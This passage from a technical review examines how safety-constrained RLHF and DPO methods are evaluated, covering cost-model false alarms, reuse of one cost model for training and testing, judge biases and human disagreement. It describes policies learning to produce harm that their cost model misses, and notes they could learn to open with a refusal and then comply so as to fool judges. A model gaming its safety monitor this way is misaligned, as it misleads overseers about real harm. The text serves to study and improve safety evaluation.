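The larger comparison uses two policies' responses to 1,000 prompts. One policy was trained with Safe RLHF and the other with CS-RLHF. Both cost models scored all the responses, and the published human verdicts cover those that a cost model classified as safe.

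| Policy | Cost model | Responses classified as safe | Of these, harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

Pandit and colleagues say that their cost model agrees with people about 92% of the time, but this figure covers only the responses the model classified as safe. By that measure, the Safe RLHF cost model does slightly better. The two models differ mainly in their false alarms. People judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to be safe, but its cost model classified only 86 of those as safe, so it must have flagged at least 628 safe responses as unsafe.

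The results on another test are even harder to reconcile with earlier work. Pandit and colleagues evaluated the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 harmful responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Flagging every response would have given 53.4%. Dai and colleagues measured accuracies of 84.5% to 95.6% on their own test data. A CS-RLHF cost model trained on the Safe RLHF training data scored 97.0%.

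Liu and colleagues' results also conflict with such a high rate of false alarms. They found that Beaver-v1, the policy from the first round of Safe RLHF, had an average cost of −11.64, with a standard deviation of 10.14. If those costs follow a bell curve, the cost model flagged about 13% of the responses, compared with 91% for Pandit and colleagues' Safe RLHF policy. Their prompts included many attempts to get around safety training, which may explain part of the gap. Differences in the cost model's version, input format or threshold could explain more. The false alarms in their tests are real but may not be typical of Safe RLHF cost models.

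### How a policy can pass its own test

A cost model's false alarms make a policy look more harmful than it is, and the harm it misses makes the policy look safer. Training against the cost model changes the balance between these errors, because it removes the responses the model flags, whether or not they are harmful, and leaves the harmful ones it misses.

Suppose a reference policy gives 100 responses. Sixty are safe, 36 are harmful and flagged, and four are harmful but missed. Training then produces a policy that never gives a flagged response and otherwise behaves as before.

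| | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful and flagged | 36 | 0 |
| Harmful and missed | 4 | 4 |
| Violation rate according to the cost model | 36% | 0% |
| True violation rate | 40% | 6.25% |
| Cost model's accuracy | 96% | 93.75% |
| Share of harmful responses it catches | 90% | 0% |

The trained policy is much safer, but its true violation rate is $4/64$, or 6.25%, while the cost model's estimate is 0%. If the limit were 5%, the policy would pass by that estimate despite violating the constraint. Checking the cost model's accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since accuracy falls by only about two points while the share of harmful responses it catches drops from 90% to zero. Scoring more responses wouldn't help, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of 0% more precise.

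The example assumes that training doesn't make the missed responses more common. But a harmful answer that escapes the cost model may also be more helpful than a safe one, and then training favours it. Suppose each missed response has a reward 0.2 higher than a safe response, and the cost model gives both the same cost. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of a missed response by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, so the result depends on the strength of the KL penalty:

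| β | Odds of a missed response multiplied by | Violation rate according to the cost model | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 0% | 78% |

With $\beta = 0.05$, the trained policy is more harmful than the reference policy, even though the cost model flags none of its responses. Increasing $\lambda$ would not help, because the multiplier only scales cost differences that the cost model detects.

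### Which studies use the same cost model twice?

Some overlap between training and evaluation is common, but studies reuse their cost models in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a method included in the table that aims to guarantee that a policy meets its cost limit with high probability.

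| Method | What the cost model does in training | Cost model that scores the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Scores new responses and sets λ | A separate model, trained on labels from the same three rounds |
| MoCAN | Chooses λ and relabels the training pairs | The same model |
| C-DPO | Relabels pairs, adjusts λ and helps choose the final policy | The same model |
| HC-RLHF | Defines the cost limit | The same model, on held-out prompts |
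| CS-RLHF | Supplies the safety penalty | The same model, with human reviewers for other tests |

MoCAN computes every cost with a public cost model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. Huang and colleagues call it a surrogate for the ground truth, so the cost reductions they measured are reductions in that model's scores. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained policies' responses with those of the reference policy.

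In C-DPO, the cost model that guides every round of training also scores the final policy on test prompts. Liu and colleagues chose this to keep training and evaluation consistent and allow a fair comparison with other methods. They say the cost model was trained on the entire BeaverTails dataset. If "entire" includes the test portion, the cost model was trained on the test prompts too.

HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside, trains a policy on the rest, and then scores the policy's responses to the held-out prompts with the same cost model used in training. If an upper estimate of the average cost is within the limit, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". This guards against a policy that does well only on the training prompts, but the guarantee is about the average learned cost. If the cost model misses a kind of harm on the training prompts, it will probably miss it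 on the held-out prompts too.

The position of the cost limit in HC-RLHF's guarantee is also partly arbitrary, because the cost model is trained only on comparisons, which don't determine where zero is on the scale. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately leave out the part of the loss that classifies responses as safe or unsafe.

### Shared labels and choosing λ

Training a second cost model removes some shared errors, but not those that come from the labels. Suppose annotators often marked harmful instructions as safe when the instructions began with a warning. Any cost model that learns those labels well will tend to repeat the mistake, whatever its architecture or training seed.

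In the example with 64 remaining responses, suppose three of the four missed responses are of this kind and the first cost model missed the fourth by chance. A second cost model trained on the same labels could catch the fourth but would probably miss the other three. Its estimate of the violation rate would then be $1/64$, or 1.6%, instead of the true 6.25%. The two cost models would nearly agree, but that would be weak evidence that the policy is safe.

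Dai and colleagues never used the unified cost model in Safe RLHF to train a policy, so the policies couldn't exploit its particular errors. However, its labels came from the same pool as those for the other cost models, which limits its independence as a judge. It has an advantage over the first-round cost model because it also learned from labelled responses by later policies, but the team collected all of these responses before training the final policy.

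An evaluator that had no role in training can still give biased results if it is used to choose $\lambda$. Suppose a developer trains 15 policies with different values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that a second cost model scores lowest. If all 15 have the same true average cost and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest estimate will be about 0.9 too low on average. The developer can correct this by scoring new responses from the chosen policy. But if the second cost model misses some kind of harm, the developer may also have selected a policy that produces more of it. Scoring new responses with the same model won't reveal this, so the final test needs an evaluator that wasn't used to choose $\lambda$.

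### Comparing the cost model with an independent scorer

The best-known evidence that a learned score can mislead comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a "gold" reward model to measure over-optimisation against a second reward model trained on its labels. Because the gold model supplied those labels, the second model's errors came only from failing to reproduce the gold model's judgements. With human labels, annotators' mistakes would add to these errors. However, the experiments measured general response quality, and a cost model might behave differently.

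Pandit and colleagues compared two cost models by training policies with them and asking people to judge the responses. They paired each cost model with both Safe RLHF's training method, in which $\lambda$ changes, and CS-RLHF's, which keeps $\lambda$ fixed and applies a penalty only when the average cost is above the limit. The table gives the share of responses that people judged safe.

| Cost model used in training | Safe RLHF's training method | CS-RLHF's training method |
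|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| CS-RLHF | 75.3% | 93.6% |

Replacing the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 11 points with one training method and 23 points with the other. So the choice of cost model can affect a policy's safety at least as much as the training method does. But the prompts came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues built to train and test their CS-RLHF cost model, which probably helped that model. Their labelling rule treats information as unsafe if it could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent. If the reviewers applied the same rule, they shared the cost model's definition of harm, even though they were independent of the model itself.

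The human verdicts on the 1,000 CS-RLHF responses are close to the worked example. The CS-RLHF cost model flagged 102 responses from the policy it had helped to train, for a measured violation rate of 10.2%. Of the 898 responses it classified as safe, people judged 56 to be harmful. The true rate is therefore at least 5.6%, and would reach 15.8% if all the flagged responses were harmful too.

In a separate experiment, Pandit and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 30, and their cost model classified every response as safe, including the responses to attacks. Many of the answers also became much less helpful. They describe this as strong enforcement of safety, but the same cost model supplied the penalty and judged the result. If the cost model missed as much harm there as in the test of 1,000 prompts, the true rate of harmful responses would be about 6%, not the measured 0%.

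XSTest provides a small test of whether a cost model overrates the policy it helped train. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. By the CS-RLHF cost model's count, the CS-RLHF policy handled 434 of the 450 prompts correctly, while people counted 416. For the Safe RLHF policy, the counts were 412 and 400. The cost model's count was therefore 18 prompts too high for its own policy and 12 too high for the other. We would expect a gap in this direction from reusing the cost model, but a difference of six prompts could easily be chance.

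The Safe RLHF cost model did very badly on XSTest. For the Safe RLHF policy, it identified a correct answer on only 18 of the harmless prompts and a correct refusal on 14 of the harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to keywords, but a cost model that flags nearly everything would get the same result, and a misplaced threshold could also cause that.

In another experiment, Pandit and colleagues applied more optimisation after training. They generated ten responses from a policy for each of 80 prompts and kept the one with the best combination of reward and cost. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected CS-RLHF responses to be safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF, so 5% of the CS-RLHF responses were still harmful. Without figures for other numbers of candidates, the experiment can't show whether choosing from more would raise or lower that rate. Their theory suggests a risk,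 because errors in the scores can have a larger effect as the number of candidates grows.

Evidence also suggests that training against a cost model reduces real harm. In MoCAN, a larger $\lambda$ made policies safer and less helpful according to both the cost model and GPT-4 Turbo. In Safe RLHF, human annotators and the unified cost model both classified far fewer responses as harmful after three rounds. But Safe RLHF trained a new cost model on fresh labels in each round, which offline methods normally don't do.

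None of these studies tracks a cost model's score and an independent measure of harm as optimisation steadily increases. To do this, a developer could train policies with several values of $\beta$ and have people label a sample of responses from each. If the violation rate measured by the cost model kept falling while the rate from human labels levelled off or rose, the results would show where the cost model had stopped being a useful guide.

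### What reuse is good for

The training problem sets a limit on the average learned cost, so the learned cost is the right measure of whether the optimiser solved that problem. For example, Huang and colleagues predicted how much the average cost would fall, and a cost model with a different scale couldn't have shown whether they were right.

The guarantee behind CS-RLHF also applies to the learned cost. Pandit and colleagues prove that the ideal policy exceeds its average-cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if the fixed penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 10, for example, keeping the excess below 0.1 requires a weight of at least 100. Testing with the same cost model can show whether a trained network behaves as the theorem predicts, but not whether the cost model measures harm accurately.

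Reusing the cost model also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If a policy fails according to the cost model it was trained with, training hasn't met the stated limit, perhaps because $\lambda$ was too low or the network didn't get close enough to the ideal policy. If it passes that test but fails an independent one, the cost model may be missing some harm or the independent evaluator may be wrong, so the developer should read the responses on which the two disagree.

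Liu and colleagues used one cost model for several methods to put the results on a common scale. But the comparison is fair only if the cost model's errors affect all the methods equally. A method that optimises harder against the cost model may get a lower average cost partly by producing more responses whose cost the model underestimates.

### Reducing the overlap

The most direct safeguard is to check the policy with a second cost model that wasn't used to train it and that learned from different annotators' labels. In the worked example, suppose this second model catches 90% of harmful responses and its misses are unrelated to those of the first. It would flag an average of 3.6 of the four remaining harmful responses, giving a violation rate of about 5.6%, close to the true 6.25%. It would also flag some safe responses, so the developer would need to know its false alarm rate.

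People or a model judge can provide another independent check. If human labels are scarce, it makes sense to spend many of them on responses that the first cost model classified as safe, because those contain the harm that it missed. The full violation rate is then

$$\text{violation rate} = f\,h_f + (1-f)\,h_s,$$

where $f$ is the share of responses that the cost model flags, and $h_f$ and $h_s$ are the shares of flagged and unflagged responses that people judge harmful. In the worked example, $f = 0$ and $h_s = 6.25\%$, so the whole rate comes from responses that the cost model would have passed.

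Some developers may prefer an ensemble of several cost models. Suppose three models each miss 10% of harmful responses, and a response counts as harmful if any of them flags it. If their misses are unrelated, the ensemble misses only 0.1%. If they all learned from the same faulty labels, it might still miss nearly 10%. If each model also wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and these errors are unrelated, the ensemble wrongly flags about 14% of them, and a policy trained against it may refuse many harmless requests.

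An ensemble of cost models used in training has the same problem as a single cost model, because the policy can learn to produce violations that every member misses. A developer with three cost models could train against two and keep the third for the final test.

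## What do model judges and human reviewers add?

A final test should use an evaluator that doesn't share the errors of the cost models used in training. A developer can prompt a general language model to judge the responses, or ask people to read them. Either may catch harm that a cost model misses. But model judges are sensitive to details of the test unrelated to safety, and people often disagree about what counts as harm.

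### Two ways to use a model judge

In pairwise judging, the judge sees one prompt with two responses, usually from different policies, and picks the safer one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) includes the full instructions for one such judge. They contain an explanation of the task, two worked examples, and the user's request with two responses labelled (a) and (b). The judge must answer (a), (b) or "Tie". A policy's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

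In absolute judging, the judge sees one response with its prompt, and often a written definition of harm, and classifies the response as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a general model or a language model fine-tuned for this kind of task, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) asked the judge for a verdict and a short reason, and in half of the instructions also asked it to assess each claim in the response separately before deciding.

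The share of responses that an absolute judge classifies as unsafe estimates the violation rate. It can't show whether a policy meets an expected-cost constraint, because a label doesn't measure how far a response is from the border between safe and harmful.

### Why a win rate cannot show that a limit is met

Suppose a pairwise judge makes no mistakes. It picks the safe response when only one is safe and calls a tie otherwise. Let $a$ be the reference policy's violation rate and $b$ the trained policy's, and suppose the two policies' failures are unrelated. The trained policy then wins a share $a(1-b)$ of the comparisons and loses a share $b(1-a)$, so

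$$\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}} = \frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

This ratio depends on how much the odds of harm have fallen, not on how high they still are. The table gives two invented cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's violation rate | 60% | 10% |
| **Trained policy's violation rate** | **30%** | **3%** |
| Comparisons won | 42% | 9.7% |
| Comparisons lost | 12% | 2.7% |
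| Ties | 46% | 87.6% |
| Win rate, leaving out ties | 78% | 78% |
| Win rate, counting a tie as half a win | 65% | 53.5% |

Excluding ties, both trained policies win 78% of their comparisons, although the first gives harmful responses ten times as often as the second. Only the second would meet a 5% limit on the violation rate. When ties count as half a win, the more harmful policy gets the higher win rate because its reference policy was so much worse.

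If the judge also ranks pairs of harmful responses, the win rate can be even more misleading. A policy whose answers are always harmful, but slightly milder than its reference's, would win every comparison despite a violation rate of 100%.

A developer who knew $a$ could calculate $b$ from the formula. But measuring $a$ requires absolute judgements of the reference policy's responses, and it would be simpler to collect absolute judgements of the trained policy's responses instead.

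### How often do judges agree with people?

Agreement between a judge and human reviewers is hard to interpret when harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator uses each label. For example, two evaluators who each mark 10% of responses as harmful would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

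Recent model judges agree well with human labels on small samples. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 conversations, or 89.7%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collected two human labels for each of 90 responses and found a $\kappa$ of 0.71 between its judge and the annotators, compared with 0.76 between the annotators. On 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

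Even a judge with 90% accuracy can be too inaccurate to check a strict limit. Suppose a policy's true violation rate is 5%, and the judge classifies 90% of harmful responses and 90% of safe ones correctly. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones, for a measured rate of 14%. A developer can correct the measured rate, but only with a good estimate of both error rates.

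Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, $\kappa$ between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A judge that did well on one mixture of prompts may therefore do worse on another.

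Agreement looks lower when judges compare pairs of responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs, and the judges agreed with human annotators on 62% to 71% of them. Part of the gap may arise because the judges were instructed to call a tie when two responses were equally safe, whereas the annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels for responses from models under attack, reports the most pessimistic result. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four dedicated safety classifiers were right only slightly more than half the time. Classifiers sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem.

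However, people labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. If 90% of a policy's responses were easy and a judge got all of those right but only 55% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 95.5%. The study also can't show how much harm the first classifier missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag.

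False alarms add up when a test draws many responses. One attack generates up to 10,000 responses to a request and counts as successful if a judge flags any of them. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved this attack from the most successful to the least successful. False alarms also make it hard for a developer to show that a policy gives no harmful responses. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a sample of 300 safe responses has a 95% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

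### Apologies, answer order and style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured whether judges react to features that don't affect safety. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot couldn't respond. The copy was otherwise identical, including any harmful content, so the correct answer was always a tie.

Most judges preferred the apologetic copy. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate. With GPT-4o, the difference was 83 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's responses raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points.

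Judges' bias toward apologies matters particularly for offline preference training. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a policy could learn to open with a refusal and then comply. A pairwise judge might give such a policy a high win rate for safety. Huang and colleagues evaluated MoCAN and PECAN with GPT-4 Turbo, the judge with the strongest preference for apologies.

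The order of the responses had an even larger effect in the realistic test, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second response. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four families of open models from 2024 picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order was reversed. Those judges were comparing general quality, and some of the responses were probably close. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels a consistent preference for one position but turns many comparisons into ties.

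When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen responses without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points, a smaller effect than people often assume. Repeating the same comparison sometimes changed the verdict, even at settings meant to remove randomness. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its answers, although its overall win rates moved by less than 1 point.

Absolute judges have similar weaknesses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in other styles. A human reviewer's labels for the rewritten responses almost exactly matched the original labels. The table shows how four safety classifiers performed when the responses were rewritten to read like stories.

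| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original | Harmful responses missed, story | Safe responses flagged, original | Safe responses flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the classifiers became more lenient. With only 50 responses of each kind, a single response makes a difference of 2 percentage points, but HarmBench missed 12 more harmful responses than before. Bullet points and a formal news style had smaller effects on most of the classifiers. If preference training shifts a policy towards narrative answers, its measured violation rate could fall even if its answers are no less harmful.

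### How the judge's instructions change the rate

Zhang wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them used the same definition of harm, which required specific, usable information. The judge used each version to grade the same stored responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's violation rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on the wording. GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%, a small difference but enough to change whether it meets a 5% limit.

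Requests to reproduce copyrighted text account for much of this variation. They made up a quarter of the prompts, and their measured rate differed by 39.6 points between versions, which is enough to shift the overall rate by about 10 points. No other category's rate moved by more than 5.4 points. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which version was right. A developer could at least settle on the wording before testing and report results for several versions.

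Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated changes in a safety policy's wording from changes in its meaning. Their judges read the policy along with transcripts of AI agents at work. Three people checked that certain rewrites of the policy kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occur when the same judge repeats the same task. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge in the study, showed no such excess.

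Changing the standard itself had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, seem to find the opposite. They gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety, one of which counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. In a multilingual test, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy. The judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well when asked to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

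Weng and colleagues changed how serious a violation had to be and deliberately included many borderline transcripts. Alloula and colleagues mostly tested judgements of users' requests, using definitions that contradicted what models usually learn about safety. It may be easier to make a judge stricter or more lenient about borderline cases than to make it apply an unfamiliar definition of harm. If so, a developer who gives a judge the 14 harm categories from Safe RLHF can't assume that it applies them as the original annotators did. The developer would need to check the judge on cases where those categories conflict with what models usually learn.

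### Judges related to the policy

A judge can also favour a policy because both come from the same model family. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges rated the same model's responses. A Qwen judge gave responses from Qwen models 62.0% support, while judges from three other families gave them 54.4% on average. All four families showed such a gap, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others would have been misleading, because the Qwen responses were better.

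Familiarity seems to be part of the explanation. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge, and adjusting for predictability shrank the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to their own families.

These studies measured general quality, and the evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker for safety. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to pass responses from their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Gemini judge on mental-health conversations and also found no sign of favouritism. But it measured only how often the two judges agreed, which doesn't show whether either was more lenient towards its own family. They agreed on 41% to 62% of verdicts,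 depending on the model being judged, so the choice of judge could change many verdicts even without favouritism.

A judge is more closely connected to the model it evaluates when it also supplied that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on data from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then used both large models as judges to compare the trained copies. Their bias score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for the model trained on its data exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that model. If that judge gives the model a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

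| How the judge is related to the training data | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Wrote the responses used for supervised fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| Ranked the pairs used for DPO | 5.2% |
| Same series as the model that wrote the responses | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The DPO figure is the most relevant here. If the two judges' win rates average 50%, a score of 5.2% means that one judge gives the trained model a win rate of 52.6% and the other gives it 47.4%. That bias is modest, but the estimate comes from one small model and one pair of judges, and again from comparisons of quality. In a related experiment, rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style cut the bias between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

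For a safety test, a shared definition of harm may matter more than style. If the model that labelled the training data also judges the policy, it will probably repeat its labelling mistakes, much as a second cost model trained on the same labels would.

### How well do people agree about harm?

Human reviewers agree more on some sets of prompts than on others. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of 500 cases, with a $\kappa$ of 0.82. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and had a lower $\kappa$ of 0.55. Annotators agreed most on prompts that were completely safe or completely harmful.

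Judging responses can be even harder. *DisaBench* (2026) studies harm to disabled people, and agreement among its annotators on whether a response was harmful averaged only $\kappa = 0.31$. Agreement was lowest for subtle harms such as pity. When rating prompts, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability, so the choice of reviewers can affect the result.

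How a study handles disagreement among annotators can also change the violation rate it reports. In *DisaBench*, 17.5% of the responses on which annotators agreed were harmful. A fifth person then settled the disputed cases, judging 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate rose because disputed responses were more than twice as likely to be harmful as the others. If the limit were 20%, the models would pass only if the disputed responses were left out.

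Two reviewers can also differ in how readily they call something harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 exchanges as harmful and another marked 103. The model judge marked 163 and agreed with the first annotator more than the second annotator did. With only the first annotator, the judge would have appeared nearly perfectly calibrated.

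Agreement between reviewers also depends on which model they are rating. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses for harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to $\kappa$ that works for larger groups, was 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.69 for Pixtral 12B's. Reviewers who agree about a reference policy's responses may therefore agree less about the trained policy's.

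### Written guidelines and dual-use requests

Reviewers sometimes disagree about a response because they apply different rules. A dual-use request, such as a question about picking locks, is one whose answer could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. One reviewer may judge the response by what the user probably wants, and another by whether a criminal could use it. Pandit and colleagues' rule for CS-RLHF ignores the user's intent. A rule that took intent into account would probably give a lower violation rate for the same responses.

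Guidelines also differ on whether harmful advice has to work, so a violation rate means little without the rule used to label responses. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. Zhang's definition requires usable information, so the same response might count as harmless under it.

Weng and colleagues drew their test transcripts from 1,476 agent transcripts that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels differed for about 10% of the 1,476. If all of these went from unsafe to safe under the lenient standard, as we would expect, the violation rate would fall by about 10 percentage points. The much larger shifts among model judges aren't directly comparable, because Weng and colleagues chose their 300 test transcripts so that the two human labels differed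 for half of them.

### When are people the better standard?

If a developer claims that people would find at most 5% of a policy's responses harmful, human verdicts are the right standard by definition. People are also needed to measure how often a model judge is wrong, especially after training has changed the style of the responses or when the harm depends on local knowledge. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on recent slang and events. Explaining the unfamiliar terms improved the judges' scores by about 10% on average, but this required someone who knew what the terms meant.

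Human review is less suitable for large tests. At an assumed price of $1 per label, three reviews of each of 5,000 responses would cost $15,000, and the developer would have to pay again for every new version of the policy. There are also other costs, such as the extra pay for safety-related work and the access to mental-health support that annotators working with Alloula and colleagues received.

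Some projects save money by collecting one label per item. *SalamahBench* found high agreement between annotators on its first 500 prompts, then used a single annotator for each of the other 10,254. This required 11,254 labels, instead of 21,508 with two per prompt. If annotators had disagreed at the same rate on the remaining prompts, a second annotator would have disputed about 570 of the single labels.

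A well-tested model judge may be at least as good as a single untrained reviewer. Annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. For Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, specialists compared responses about child sexual abuse and agreed 97% of the time. The tasks were different, but training and a narrow definition probably helped the specialists agree. Expertise is essential when harm depends on technical details, since a general reviewer can't tell whether instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work.

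For most developers, it makes sense to have a model judge classify a large sample and experts review a random part of it, including responses that the judge passed. The experts should label the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence them. On dual-use requests, they could apply both a strict and a lenient rule, so that readers can see how much the violation rate depends on the choice of rule.

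## What violation rates have been reported, and can they be compared?

Few published figures show whether an offline method keeps harmful responses below a given rate, such as 5%. The papers that introduced the main methods mostly report win rates, average costs or points on a plot. They also use different starting models, prompts and evaluators, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing the results directly.

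The table collects results for SACPO (Wachi and colleagues), C-DPO (Liu and colleagues), MoCAN and PECAN (Huang and colleagues), and BSO (Nguyen and colleagues). Nguyen and colleagues also trained SafeDPO models for comparison.

| Method | Starting model | Test prompts and responses | Evaluator | Reported result | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO, λ = 4 | Alpaca-7B | 83 red-team prompts, each answer judged three times | GPT-4 | Wins 80.5% against the starting model | None |
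| C-DPO, λ = 1 | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, 5 responses each | Cost model used in training | Average cost −9.47 | Average cost of at most 0 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | Same | Same | Same | Average cost −0.58 | Same |
| MoCAN, strictest margin | Alpaca-7B | Distinct PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, 2 responses each | Cost model used in training | Average cost reduced by 5.00 to 5.39 | Reduction of at least 5.4 |
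| MoCAN and PECAN | Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF's red-team prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rates, as plotted points | None for the win rate |
| SafeDPO and BSO | Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, 1 response each | A cost model, plus DeepSeek-V4 for Llama | Share of harmless responses, as plotted points | None for this share |

None of the limits in the last column is a maximum violation rate. The fixed version of PD-DPO isn't designed to meet any particular limit.

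The results for SACPO, C-DPO, MoCAN and PECAN date from 2024 and come from models that were small even by that year's standards. They show how each method changed one model, but not how safe a current model would be after the same training.

### SACPO and the 83 prompts

Wachi and colleagues tested safety on the 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study. They gave GPT-4 each trained model's answer alongside the starting model's, and it scored both for harmlessness from 0 to 10. They tested helpfulness on 129 AlpacaEval prompts that were unlikely to lead to harmful content.

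The researchers had good reason to separate the two sets. In early experiments, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers did. When every prompt is dangerous, a judge may rate an answer as helpful just because it is safe.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO for safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
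| SACPO, λ = 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, λ = 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, λ = 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, λ = 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| SACPO with KTO for the helpfulness stage, λ = 10 | 59.5% | 85.6% |
| P-SACPO, 75% weight on the safer policy | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Beaver-v1, from the first round of Safe RLHF | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Several SACPO models beat Beaver-v1 on both measures, which is the paper's main empirical claim. Raising λ from 4 to 10 made the model less helpful and no safer by this measure. The harmlessness win rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about one prompt out of 83.

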